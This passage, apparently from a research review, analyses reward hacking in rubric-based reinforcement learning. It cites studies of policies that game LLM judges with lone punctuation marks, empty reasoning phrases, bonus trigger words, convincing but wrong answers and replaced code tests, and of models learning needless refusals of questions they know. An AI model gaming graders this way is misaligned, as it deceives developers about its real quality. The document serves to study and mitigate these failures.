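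*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces the problem to the weighted sum. In a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria, a response that leaves out an urgent referral loses one thirtieth of the reward and can regain it by including a reminder to drink water. The reminder is much easier to produce than a sound decision about urgency. Its proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups and credits a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes a fault that cancels the group's credit.

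Suppose the ibuprofen rubric groups the risk and the pharmacist together, with a combined weight of 1.7, and puts the other painkiller in a second group, with a weight of 0.3. Response D, which omits the risk, then earns $0.3/2.0=0.15$ instead of 0.50. But if the judge wrongly credits D with stating the risk, D still earns 1.00, because grouping does not correct the judge's verdicts.

The experimenters compared several rewards on the smaller model:

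| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum response length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum with an added appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
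| ProRubric with the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length alone does not explain the fall in appropriateness. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4, so the policy had learned little.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its explanation as an alternative to Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics leave things out. The table supports both explanations. Grouping the existing criteria recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness, and adding one missing criterion to the weighted sum recovered 8.2. The added criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so the appropriateness score may overstate its benefit. ProRubric with the added criterion still scored 11 points below the untrained model.

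Training with the weighted sum lowered the score on a more general measure of appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Whether an answer has become worse also depends on the judge. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of decided pairs and the other in 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred longer, more complete answers, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred more focused ones. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model.

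### Wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

Fixing an application error, such as the credit wrongly given to response D, requires a more accurate judge, while fixing an omission, such as the invented dosage that no criterion mentions, requires a new criterion.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an omission. A response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia, and it earns full marks because the rubric checks only the capital. In the paper's second example, the rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what a correct definition contains, so a wrong definition passes. Loose wording like this is a flaw in the rubric, just as an omission is. A judge who follows the wording has made no mistake, and the remedy is to rewrite the criterion.

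Rotating among existing criteria or switching judges while keeping the same rubric cannot supply a criterion that nobody has written. Rewriting the rubric can add the missing criterion if the author of the new criteria notices the omission. Application errors may survive a complete rewrite, because they come from how the judge reads.

### Repetition, or flaws from the start?

A new rubric may be easy to exploit even before the repeated use that causes the damage under Premise 1. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, tested model-written rubrics before training on them. For each task, a model read the rubric and wrote an answer meant to score well while being as useless as possible. The same model also wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The researchers classed nearly 99% of the tasks as hackable.

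That figure exaggerates the problem. A task counted as hackable even if the honest answer won by less than 0.20 on the reward scale. The attacker could also read the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't. But the attacks do show what was wrong with the rubrics. Of 12,147 successful attacks, about a third contained wrong content that no criterion penalised, and another third relied on loosely worded criteria.

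*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the reward before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how their scores changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. The model could therefore gain reward from the first training step by naming items without discussing them.

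The timing of the damage is also evidence against repetition as the main cause. In a repeat of the medical runs with the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300, so about 60% of the fall came in the first sixth of training, within 3,200 prompts. Appropriateness also fell in the science runs, which applied each rubric only about once on average (19,200 prompts from a set of 18,333).

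Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy for five passes through its prompts, or about 475 steps. The exploitation rate was already 39% at step 25, about a quarter of the way through the first pass, before training had used most of the rubrics. They measured this rate on test prompts whose rubrics were never used in training, so repeated exposure to those rubrics cannot explain its later rise to 65%. The policy must have learned something that applies across prompts, perhaps how to satisfy generic criteria that recur in many rubrics or how to exploit the judge's tendencies.

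Repeating training problems does little harm when the reward is accurate. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested this on mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. It compared runs that used the same total amount of data but repeated each problem a different number of times, and found no significant loss in performance with up to 25 repetitions. *Prompt replay* (2026) found that reusing a prompt every other step worked about as well as waiting 20 steps.

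Inaccurate rewards often do little harm if the policy cannot predict the errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one of those studies, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when trained with correct rewards. Errors that depend on a feature of the response are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce the feature. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced reward hacking by giving a judge known biases of this kind.

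If many of the flaws exist before training, repairing the rubrics at that stage should help. Dai and colleagues revised each rubric up to twice, keeping a new criterion only if it favoured the honest answer over the exploit. They also used the exploits to improve the instructions for writing later tasks and rubrics. On a benchmark of physician-written tasks, the full method beat training on unrepaired rubrics by 10.9 points for a 9-billion-parameter model and by 12.4 points for a 27-billion-parameter model. Most of the smaller model's gain came from improving the tasks and rubrics during training, and adding the attacker contributed 2.7 points. *RubricArmor* also repairs rubrics against deliberate attacks, but finishes before training starts. Its rubrics gave the best training results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

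Premise 1 is still partly right, because the damage grows as training continues. With the weak judge, the exploitation rate in medicine rose by 26 percentage points after the first checkpoint. In Yang and colleagues' ordinary medical run, the gold score peaked near step 240 and the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened from 29 to 44 points. But a longer run updates the policy and uses each criterion more often, so these results cannot separate the two effects. An experiment could separate them by training two policies for the same number of steps with the same judge, one repeatedly on a few hundred prompts and the other always on new prompts. If both policies learned the same shortcuts at the same speed, limiting the use of each rubric would not have protected either.

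## Which judge errors a model finds first and carries to new questions

A judge may have many flaws, but a policy often exploits only one or two in a run. Two studies from November 2026 show which flaws a policy exploits first and how much of what it learns carries over to new questions.

### Loophole exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with the correct answer. Some of these judges also accept responses that contain no mathematics, such as a single punctuation mark, a phrase that only introduces some reasoning, or a claim that the answer is correct. Of the 14 kinds of such response in the study, 13 had been collected by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Huang, Zeng and colleagues also found that when they fine-tuned a judge to make it more accurate, a policy trained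 against it learned to fool it. The less accurate original judge also accepted many of these responses, yet the policy trained against it never exploited them.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by looking at the policy as well as the judge. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge then accepts it. Suppose the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, a share $p$ of them follow the pattern, and the judge accepts the pattern on a share $f$ of problems (its false-positive rate). On average, the pattern then earns

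$$E=N\,p\,f$$

rewards per step, which is its loophole exposure. A testing programme can set an item's exposure rate directly, but loophole exposure depends on what the policy tends to write.

In one run, where the policy wrote 256 responses per step, it first exploited the judge's acceptance of a lone punctuation mark. At the start, about 2.5% of its responses were a lone punctuation mark, which the judge accepted on 69% of problems, for a loophole exposure of 4.3 accepted responses per step. The judge accepted an empty reasoning phrase on 86% of problems, but the policy wrote it only 0.7% of the time, for an exposure of 1.5.

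Lyu and colleagues found only 19 cases of such patterns in 174,760 responses from the policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so they planted the patterns. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with patterns. They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated each pattern's share of the examples, so that it was 0.3% in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. A pattern that a judge readily accepts was therefore rare in one version and more common in another, which separates the effect of how often the policy produces a pattern from the effect of how readily the judge accepts it.

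The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges. Three of the runs were controls without planted patterns. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 problems it had not trained on. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

In all 12 runs where this happened, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest loophole exposure, which Lyu and colleagues had recorded before training. Loophole exposure is the false-positive rate multiplied by the policy's tendency to produce the pattern. The false-positive rate alone would have picked the right pattern in 6 runs, and the policy's tendency alone in only 2. In 5 runs, the exploited pattern ranked first on neither measure.

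The result also helps explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three policies on hard problems with each of those judges. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the lone punctuation mark on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one.

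The planted patterns had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which loophole exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. Loophole exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model exploited first in every test.

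### How many rewards it takes

A cap on how often a criterion counts protects training only if the policy needs more rewarded examples than the cap allows. In the 12 runs with exploitation, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before exploitation set in. The timing roughly followed

$$t\approx\frac{281}{E^{1.03}},$$

where $t$ is the training step. A pattern with a loophole exposure of 4 would take hold around step 67, and one with an exposure of 2 around step 138. In the six later tests, exploitation came at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, because the policy's use of the pattern grew faster.

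These counts do not give a safe limit for other kinds of training. The AI company Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a simpler experiment, in which a model with one billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a certain word. The model received the reward every time it used the word, so the runs differed only in how common the word was at first. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at first and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached almost 48% by step 100.

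With 128 stories per step, "copper" began with a loophole exposure of about 0.4. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. One likely reason for the difference is that Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times as high, so each reward changed the policy more.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, also found that a policy that cheated more often at the start did not necessarily come to rely on cheating sooner. They recorded 325 runs on programming problems where the policy could cheat, for example by replacing the tests. The learning rate, the number of responses per problem and the order of the problems all affected the timing, and repeated runs with the same settings differed. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' result because they ranked patterns within a run, where the settings are the same for every pattern.

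### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but none on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

GRPO helps to explain this, because it compares each response with others to the same prompt. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses and rejects the rest, each accepted response receives an advantage of

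$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

This is 1.62 when the judge accepts two of the eight and 0.54 when it accepts six, so a successful trick changes the policy much less in the second case. An unsuccessful trick is also penalized more on an easy prompt. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all responses to easy problems, so a pattern that they accept 60% of the time does worse there than an ordinary attempt, and training discourages it. On hard problems, where they accepted 19% to 23%, the same pattern does far better than average.

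*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that, in experiments with code, reward hacking began about 70 steps later on an easier dataset than on a harder one. Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy problems and ending with hard ones could make hacking start earlier, perhaps because honest solutions become rare just when the policy has discovered how to cheat. They used a simulator to choose four other orderings of the same problems, which delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings. A developer can therefore delay hacking by reordering prompts, without replacing any.

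Easy prompts may offer less protection when the reward comes from a rubric. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model was rewarded for following writing instructions and could earn extra reward by using the word "silver". The word took over after 38 steps when the instructions were nearly impossible to satisfy, and after 47 when the model already satisfied them perfectly. When the model could still improve gradually, the word took 58 or 77 steps to take over.

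The difference is probably whether the trick replaces the answer or adds to it. A lone punctuation mark replaces a mathematical answer and can earn no more than a correct one, whereas "silver" earned points on top of those for the task. Many rubric exploits also earn extra points this way. If all eight responses to an easy prompt meet the criteria about medical content, those criteria cancel out of the advantages, and a bulleted summary that satisfies "well-organized" can determine which response training favours.

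### Blocking the winning pattern

Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer repairs one flaw. They repeated four runs with a rule that automatically rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy still exploited a different pattern, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

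In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. A developer who tested only the judge would have repaired the wrong flaw. Loophole exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. The exception involved a pattern that the judge accepted on 30% of problems. The judge already accepted 26% of ordinary responses, so this pattern offered almost no advantage.

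Even if the judge isn't repaired, the policy can move from exploiting one flaw to exploiting another. In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. At the start, a pattern competes with ordinary answers, most of which the judge rejects. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, another has to beat its acceptance rate to gain. In the run where the first pattern was the punctuation mark, the empty reasoning phrase took hold ten steps later and eventually replaced it. An audit of the starting policy therefore predicts the first exploit better than the last.

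Unlike a repaired judge, a judge that is rotated out still has its flaw when it returns, but training can discourage responses that exploit the flaw in the meantime. Suppose five judges take turns, and only one of them accepts a certain pattern, which it does on 90% of problems. Over a full cycle, the pattern is rewarded 18% of the time. If every judge accepts 22% of ordinary responses, the pattern earns less than they do, and training should on balance discourage it. If all five judges accept the pattern on 90% of problems, rotation changes nothing. On this reasoning, premise 2 depends on premise 4, because limiting the use of each judge helps only when the others do not reward the same pattern.

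A judge without these flaws avoids the problem. One of the seven judges accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. But the study covers only 14 known patterns and one small policy, and a larger policy might find a pattern that nobody has listed. The planted patterns are also much cruder than an answer that merely implies a medical risk, so the counts and delays may not apply to rubric training.

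### Wrong answers that stay with their question

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a policy carries from its training questions to new ones. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so guessing earned more on average than "I don't know" only if the judge would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

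A lenient judge rewards some wrong answers, and the policy learns to give them. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points. On new questions, the difference was 3 points, so only about 9% of the effect carried over.

Yue and Vance confirmed this with an artificial grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen with no pattern a policy could learn. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones, as chance would predict.

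They also separated the effect of repeating questions from the effect of training longer, which the fixed-rubric experiments could not do. They kept each run at 120 steps and varied the number of questions, so that the policy trained on each question once, twice, five times or ten times. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 percentage points the second time the policy trained on a question, and by the fifth time the rise was 24 to 28 points. Another 100 steps with the same number of repetitions added at most 3 points.

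These memorised answers behave much like leaked test items. The policy benefits from them only when a question is repeated. The benefit grows with repetition and nearly disappears on new questions. Premises 1, 2 and 4 hold here.

### Twelve verdicts about former states

At its default setting, the main judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies hardly ever said "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter by raising the confidence needed to accept an answer. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers and rejected many correct ones.

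The main judge rejected some kinds of correct answers more often than others. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly named 12 capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested the trained model on other former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama refused to answer for 98% of the 187 whose capitals it had known before training, but it still named almost all the capitals of present-day countries. It had not forgotten the capitals it refused to name, because it gave the correct one in 94% of those cases when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

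To test whether a dozen verdicts could have caused this, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only those 12. The list accepted about as many answers as a proper answer key would. Llama refused to answer 5% of the unseen questions about capitals of former states when the list accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them. With a stricter list, Llama refused 31% when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were.

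The 12 questions were 1.6% of the training set. Each came up about five times in a run, with eight responses each time, so the verdicts on roughly 490 of the run's 30,720 responses decided whether the model would answer a whole category of question. Repetition was also unnecessary in a comparison on another set of questions, where a strict judge's rejections had about the same effect on new questions whether the policy trained on 3,840 questions once or on 750 about five times.

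Premise 2 fails for this kind of error. Limiting the use of each question leaves the category equally common, just as replacing every patterned triangle in an item bank leaves the pattern equally common. Premise 4 also fails, because the policy applied what it had learned to new questions. It even went further than its judge. Depending on the judge, Llama still refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that a strict judge would have accepted.

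The loss does not show up in overall scores. Policies trained with strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. The judges mainly changed which questions the policies refused, so a developer would have to count refusals by type of question to notice the loss.

Yue and Vance wrote their list of former states after noticing the rejections, so they needed to check another category. They chose questions asking which country something is in, and tested the saved models on 2,569 new questions of many kinds. Llama models trained with strict judges refused 83% of the country questions that the untrained model had answered correctly and consistently. Those trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with an answer key refused 3%.

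Losing the capitals is not reward hacking in the usual sense, because the judge withheld credit that the policy deserved. But undeserved credit also carries over when it follows a pattern. Yue and Vance divided the effect of each kind of error on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| Error in the reward | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---:|
| Accepts wrong answers with no pattern | 1% |
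| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects correct answers because the judge is strict | 17–27% |
| Accepts wrong answers that every judge accepts | 26% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects correct answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

### The form of an answer

A policy can give a long answer to any question, so a preference for long answers can carry over to new questions. In all eight runs with a grader that accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, the policy also gave longer answers to new questions. In a more extreme case, a smaller model was trained without the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point. It answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

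A judge's preference for a certain form of answer can also be useful. On one set of questions, one judge led Llama to answer in full sentences, and its answers became about twice as long. Llama then correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong.

Policies can also learn to make mistakes look convincing. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with judges that did not have the correct answers. In one setting, the judge accepted 57% of answers to 200 new problems before training and 91% after, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy did not change. But the larger judge still accepted one answer, from another policy, in which only the last sum was wrong.

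Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same thing when a model trained on its own verdicts. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also became more likely to accept the wrong answers, so neither new questions nor a new judge would have removed the problem. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was marking did remove it, reducing the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to about 1%. The model had to answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. When it could show its reasoning, acceptance and accuracy had much less room to diverge.

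### A vote of five judges

Yue and Vance also tested whether several judges together would avoid the error about former states. They used five judges from different developers and accepted an answer if at least three judges did. The vote was better than any single judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. But when Yue and Vance made it accept only 35% of answers, as the strict single judges did, it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers about former states. The Qwen policies then refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals they had known, and the Llama policies 95%. With single judges, the Qwen policies refused 53% to 82% and the Llama policies 89% to 98%.

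The majority vote failed because the judges mostly rejected the same correct answers. On this set of questions, when one of the four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two to four of the 12 answers, though Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

Better-informed judges prevented the refusals that the vote did not. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, did not refuse any questions about capitals they had known. Neither did policies trained with a judge that could see the correct answer, as long as that judge kept its default threshold.

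### Longer answers and other tasks

All these questions had short answers, and their wording made the category obvious. Llama could easily recognise a question about a capital, whereas a rubric for a medical conversation may contain a dozen criteria that apply to different parts of a long response. Yue and Vance tried to extend the study to open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate in particular categories, so they had nothing to test. The finding that single answers do not carry over to new questions also depends partly on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. During training, 8% to 17% of the policies' answers to new questions changed with the penalty, compared with 22% to 94% without it.

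Programming experiments show that some habits carry over to quite different tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat on one programming task also cheated on two other sets of problems, though less often on the harder set. How much carries over depends on the model. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 ways of cheating and tested them on 13 others. When the instructions asked for cheating, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits. When the instructions did not mention cheating, GPT-OSS still used about 25% of them and Qwen fewer than 5%. Changing the criteria may therefore stop one model's shortcuts but not another's, even if the judge stays the same.

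## Scoring a random part of a fixed rubric

The easiest way to vary a reward is to keep the rubric as it is and count only some of its criteria at a time. Yang and colleagues call this Rubric Dropout, after dropout, a common technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. They hope this will stop a policy from relying on shortcuts that satisfy a single criterion. The method only rotates criteria within an existing pool, so it tests how much protection a developer can get without writing new criteria.

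### One mask for each group of responses

At each training step, a random draw called a mask decides which of a prompt's criteria count. Let $m_j$ be 1 if the mask keeps criterion $j$ and 0 if it omits it. The reward is the usual weighted share, calculated over the criteria that remain:

$$r(x,y;m)=\frac{\sum_j m_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j m_j w_j}.$$

The developer chooses the fraction $f$ of criteria to omit from the score, and at least three criteria always count. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so judging costs don't change and the developer can keep recording the full score.

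All responses to the same prompt share a mask. If each response had its own, identical responses could get different rewards. Suppose the policy wrote response C from the ibuprofen example twice. C states the risk (weight 1.0) but does not mention a pharmacist (0.7) or another painkiller (0.3). If one copy's mask kept the risk and the painkiller, and the other's kept the pharmacist and the painkiller, their rewards would be $1.0/1.3$, or 0.77, and 0. GRPO would then make one copy more likely and the other less likely, although the text is the same. With a shared mask, both copies get the same reward, and any difference in reward between two responses comes from the judge's verdicts. The denominator is also the same for the whole group, so it cancels when GRPO standardises the rewards.

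### What random omission changes

To see what the masks do on average, take a group of responses to one prompt. Write $\delta_{ij}$ for the verdict on response $i$ under criterion $j$, minus the group's average verdict on that criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and leaving out the shared denominator, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$u_i(m)=\sum_j m_j w_j\,\delta_{ij}.$$

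Suppose the mask keeps each criterion independently with probability $1-f$. Then $m_j$ has mean $1-f$ and variance $f(1-f)$, and the other quantities do not depend on the mask. Adding up the means and variances gives

$$\mathbb E[u_i]=(1-f)\sum_j w_j\,\delta_{ij},\qquad \operatorname{Var}[u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\,\delta_{ij}^2.$$

On average, masking multiplies every response's full-rubric advantage by $1-f$, so the average masked reward still favours the same responses as the full rubric, by the same relative amounts. Dropout can therefore protect training only through the noise it adds.

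The noise is greater for a response whose advantage comes from one criterion than for one whose advantage is spread over several. Suppose all weights are 1, and compare responses from two groups of 16. The first response meets a criterion that only four of its group meet, and matches the rest of its group on everything else, so its advantage is 0.75. The second meets six criteria, each met by 14 of its group, so its advantage is 6 × 0.125, also 0.75. With a random half of the criteria omitted, both advantages average 0.375. The first response's advantage is then either 0.75 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.375, while the second's has a standard deviation of 0.15. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow the learning of a trick that works on one criterion more than the learning of a broad improvement.

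However, the formula does not distinguish a broad improvement from a broad error. The numbers would be the same if the second response earned its six points because the judge credits anything a response implies. Dropout adds as little noise to a gain from a shared error as to one from real quality, and the noise shrinks relative to the gain as the error affects more criteria.

The real method differs from this calculation in two ways. The mask omits a fixed share of the criteria, which leaves the mean unchanged and alters the variance slightly. GRPO also divides by a standard deviation that depends on the mask. If a mask kept only the painkiller criterion in the ibuprofen rubric, responses A and D would get an advantage of +1, and B and C would get −1. A criterion with a weight of 0.3 would then influence the update about as much as the whole rubric normally does. Dropout therefore gives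 minor criteria somewhat more influence than their weights alone would, although keeping at least three criteria limits this. Yang and colleagues present the variance argument as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

### Results in medicine and science

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts, whose rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, and scientific prompts, whose rubrics averaged about 27. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gold judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations in medicine and 368 questions from the ResearchQA benchmark in science, none of which were used in training. The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, late enough for reward hacking to have set in.

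| Subject and model size | Full rubric | About 30% omitted | About 50% omitted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest model, omitting half of the criteria also reduced overclaim, from 37.3% to 29.5% in science and from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine. Most of the benefit came after the gold score had peaked. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policies peaked near step 200, at 67.5 with the full rubric and 69.8 with half of it omitted. By step 600, the score had fallen 21.5 points with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half omitted, a decline about a quarter smaller.

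The gains were largest on criteria that require substance. At step 600, the gold judge passed 55.9% of criteria requiring a comparison when training had omitted half of the rubric, against 41.9% with the full rubric. For criteria requiring an example, the figures were 63.4% and 59.5%. Late in training, the ordinary policy filled its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists, while the dropout policies' answers stayed more varied. In science, every late response from the ordinary policy reached the length limit, so truncation may explain part of the fall in its gold score.

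The policies still scored well on the criteria that the masks omitted. The training judge gave the largest medical policy 97.6% of the available points on the full rubrics for its training prompts, compared with 98.0% under ordinary training.

### How firm the gains are

Yang and colleagues trained each condition only once, except the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half of the criteria omitted, which they trained twice. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for ordinary training. The largest medical gain in the table therefore disappeared in the repeat, and the 3.1-point difference between the two runs was larger than the medical gain at any model size. The science results are more convincing, since all six dropout runs beat ordinary training, by up to 7.0 points.

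The same caution applies to the choice of $f$. For the largest medical model, omitting 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% gave late gold scores of 28.7, 29.2, 28.5 and 30.1. At 60%, the score fell to 27.7, half a point below ordinary training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. This is plausible, but half a point is small compared with the variation between repeat runs. The 60% run also stopped early, so its average covers only steps 400 to 540, which should have raised its score because hacking grows with time.

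Extending training to two full passes through the prompts tested whether dropout only postpones the damage. The policy trained with half of the criteria omitted kept its lead in both subjects. Comparing the policies at equal overclaim is a stricter test, because a policy that was merely slower to hack would have the same gold score at the same level of overclaim. After the first pass, the dropout policy's gold score was higher at every matched level in medicine, by 0.2 to 2.5 points, and by 1.6 points on average in science. Late in the first 600 steps, the difference in science was 7.0 points. Much of that gain therefore seems to come from slower hacking, and a smaller part from a better trade-off between gold score and overclaim.

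In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) tested Rubric Dropout independently. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 600 steps, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Benchmark | Full rubric | 30% omitted | 50% omitted | Balanced rubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
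| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

Dropout helped on all four benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers, so a judge's preferences cannot explain the gain there. On ResearchQA, dropout raised the score even though the full-rubric policy had hardly declined from its peak of 80.0, so some of the benefit may have little to do with preventing a late collapse.

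The last column shows a method that uses every criterion at every step. Xia and colleagues sorted the criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. They standardised the group's scores within each dimension and gave the dimensions equal weight. Without this balancing, a dimension with many criteria dominates the sum, and the policy can give up conciseness to gain points elsewhere. Balancing clearly beat dropout in chat and science and roughly matched it in medicine, where the rubrics were already more even. So some of the harm that dropout reduces comes from how the rubric adds up its criteria, and a developer can reduce that part without rotating the criteria.

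Neither method can reward a quality that no criterion mentions. For chat, Xia and colleagues also trained a policy without a rubric, using only a reward model of general preferences, and it averaged 77.1. Arena-Hard also measures general preferences, which favours a policy trained this way. Still, the result suggests that the rubrics omitted qualities that reweighting or sampling their criteria could not recover.

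Omitting criteria can also lower a policy's score. When Yazdani and colleagues trained with GPT-5.5 as the judge and a random half of the criteria, the policy met 2.3 percentage points fewer criteria on new prompts than with the full rubric. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes for a policy to exploit, so omitting criteria has less benefit to offset the lost information. But they measured this with the training judge and had no separate gold judge, so we can't tell whether the answers themselves were worse.

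### Criteria that repeat one another

Rubrics written by language models often state one requirement several times. For a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common joint injury, one of Yang and colleagues' rubrics has four criteria about the anatomy that makes young children vulnerable. One requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. If a mask omits one of these criteria, the others can still reward much the same content.

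Suppose three criteria are exact duplicates and the mask omits each one independently with a 50% chance. It removes the requirement only if it omits all three, which happens with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. If the mask must instead omit exactly eight of the rubric's 16 criteria, the chance falls to 10%.

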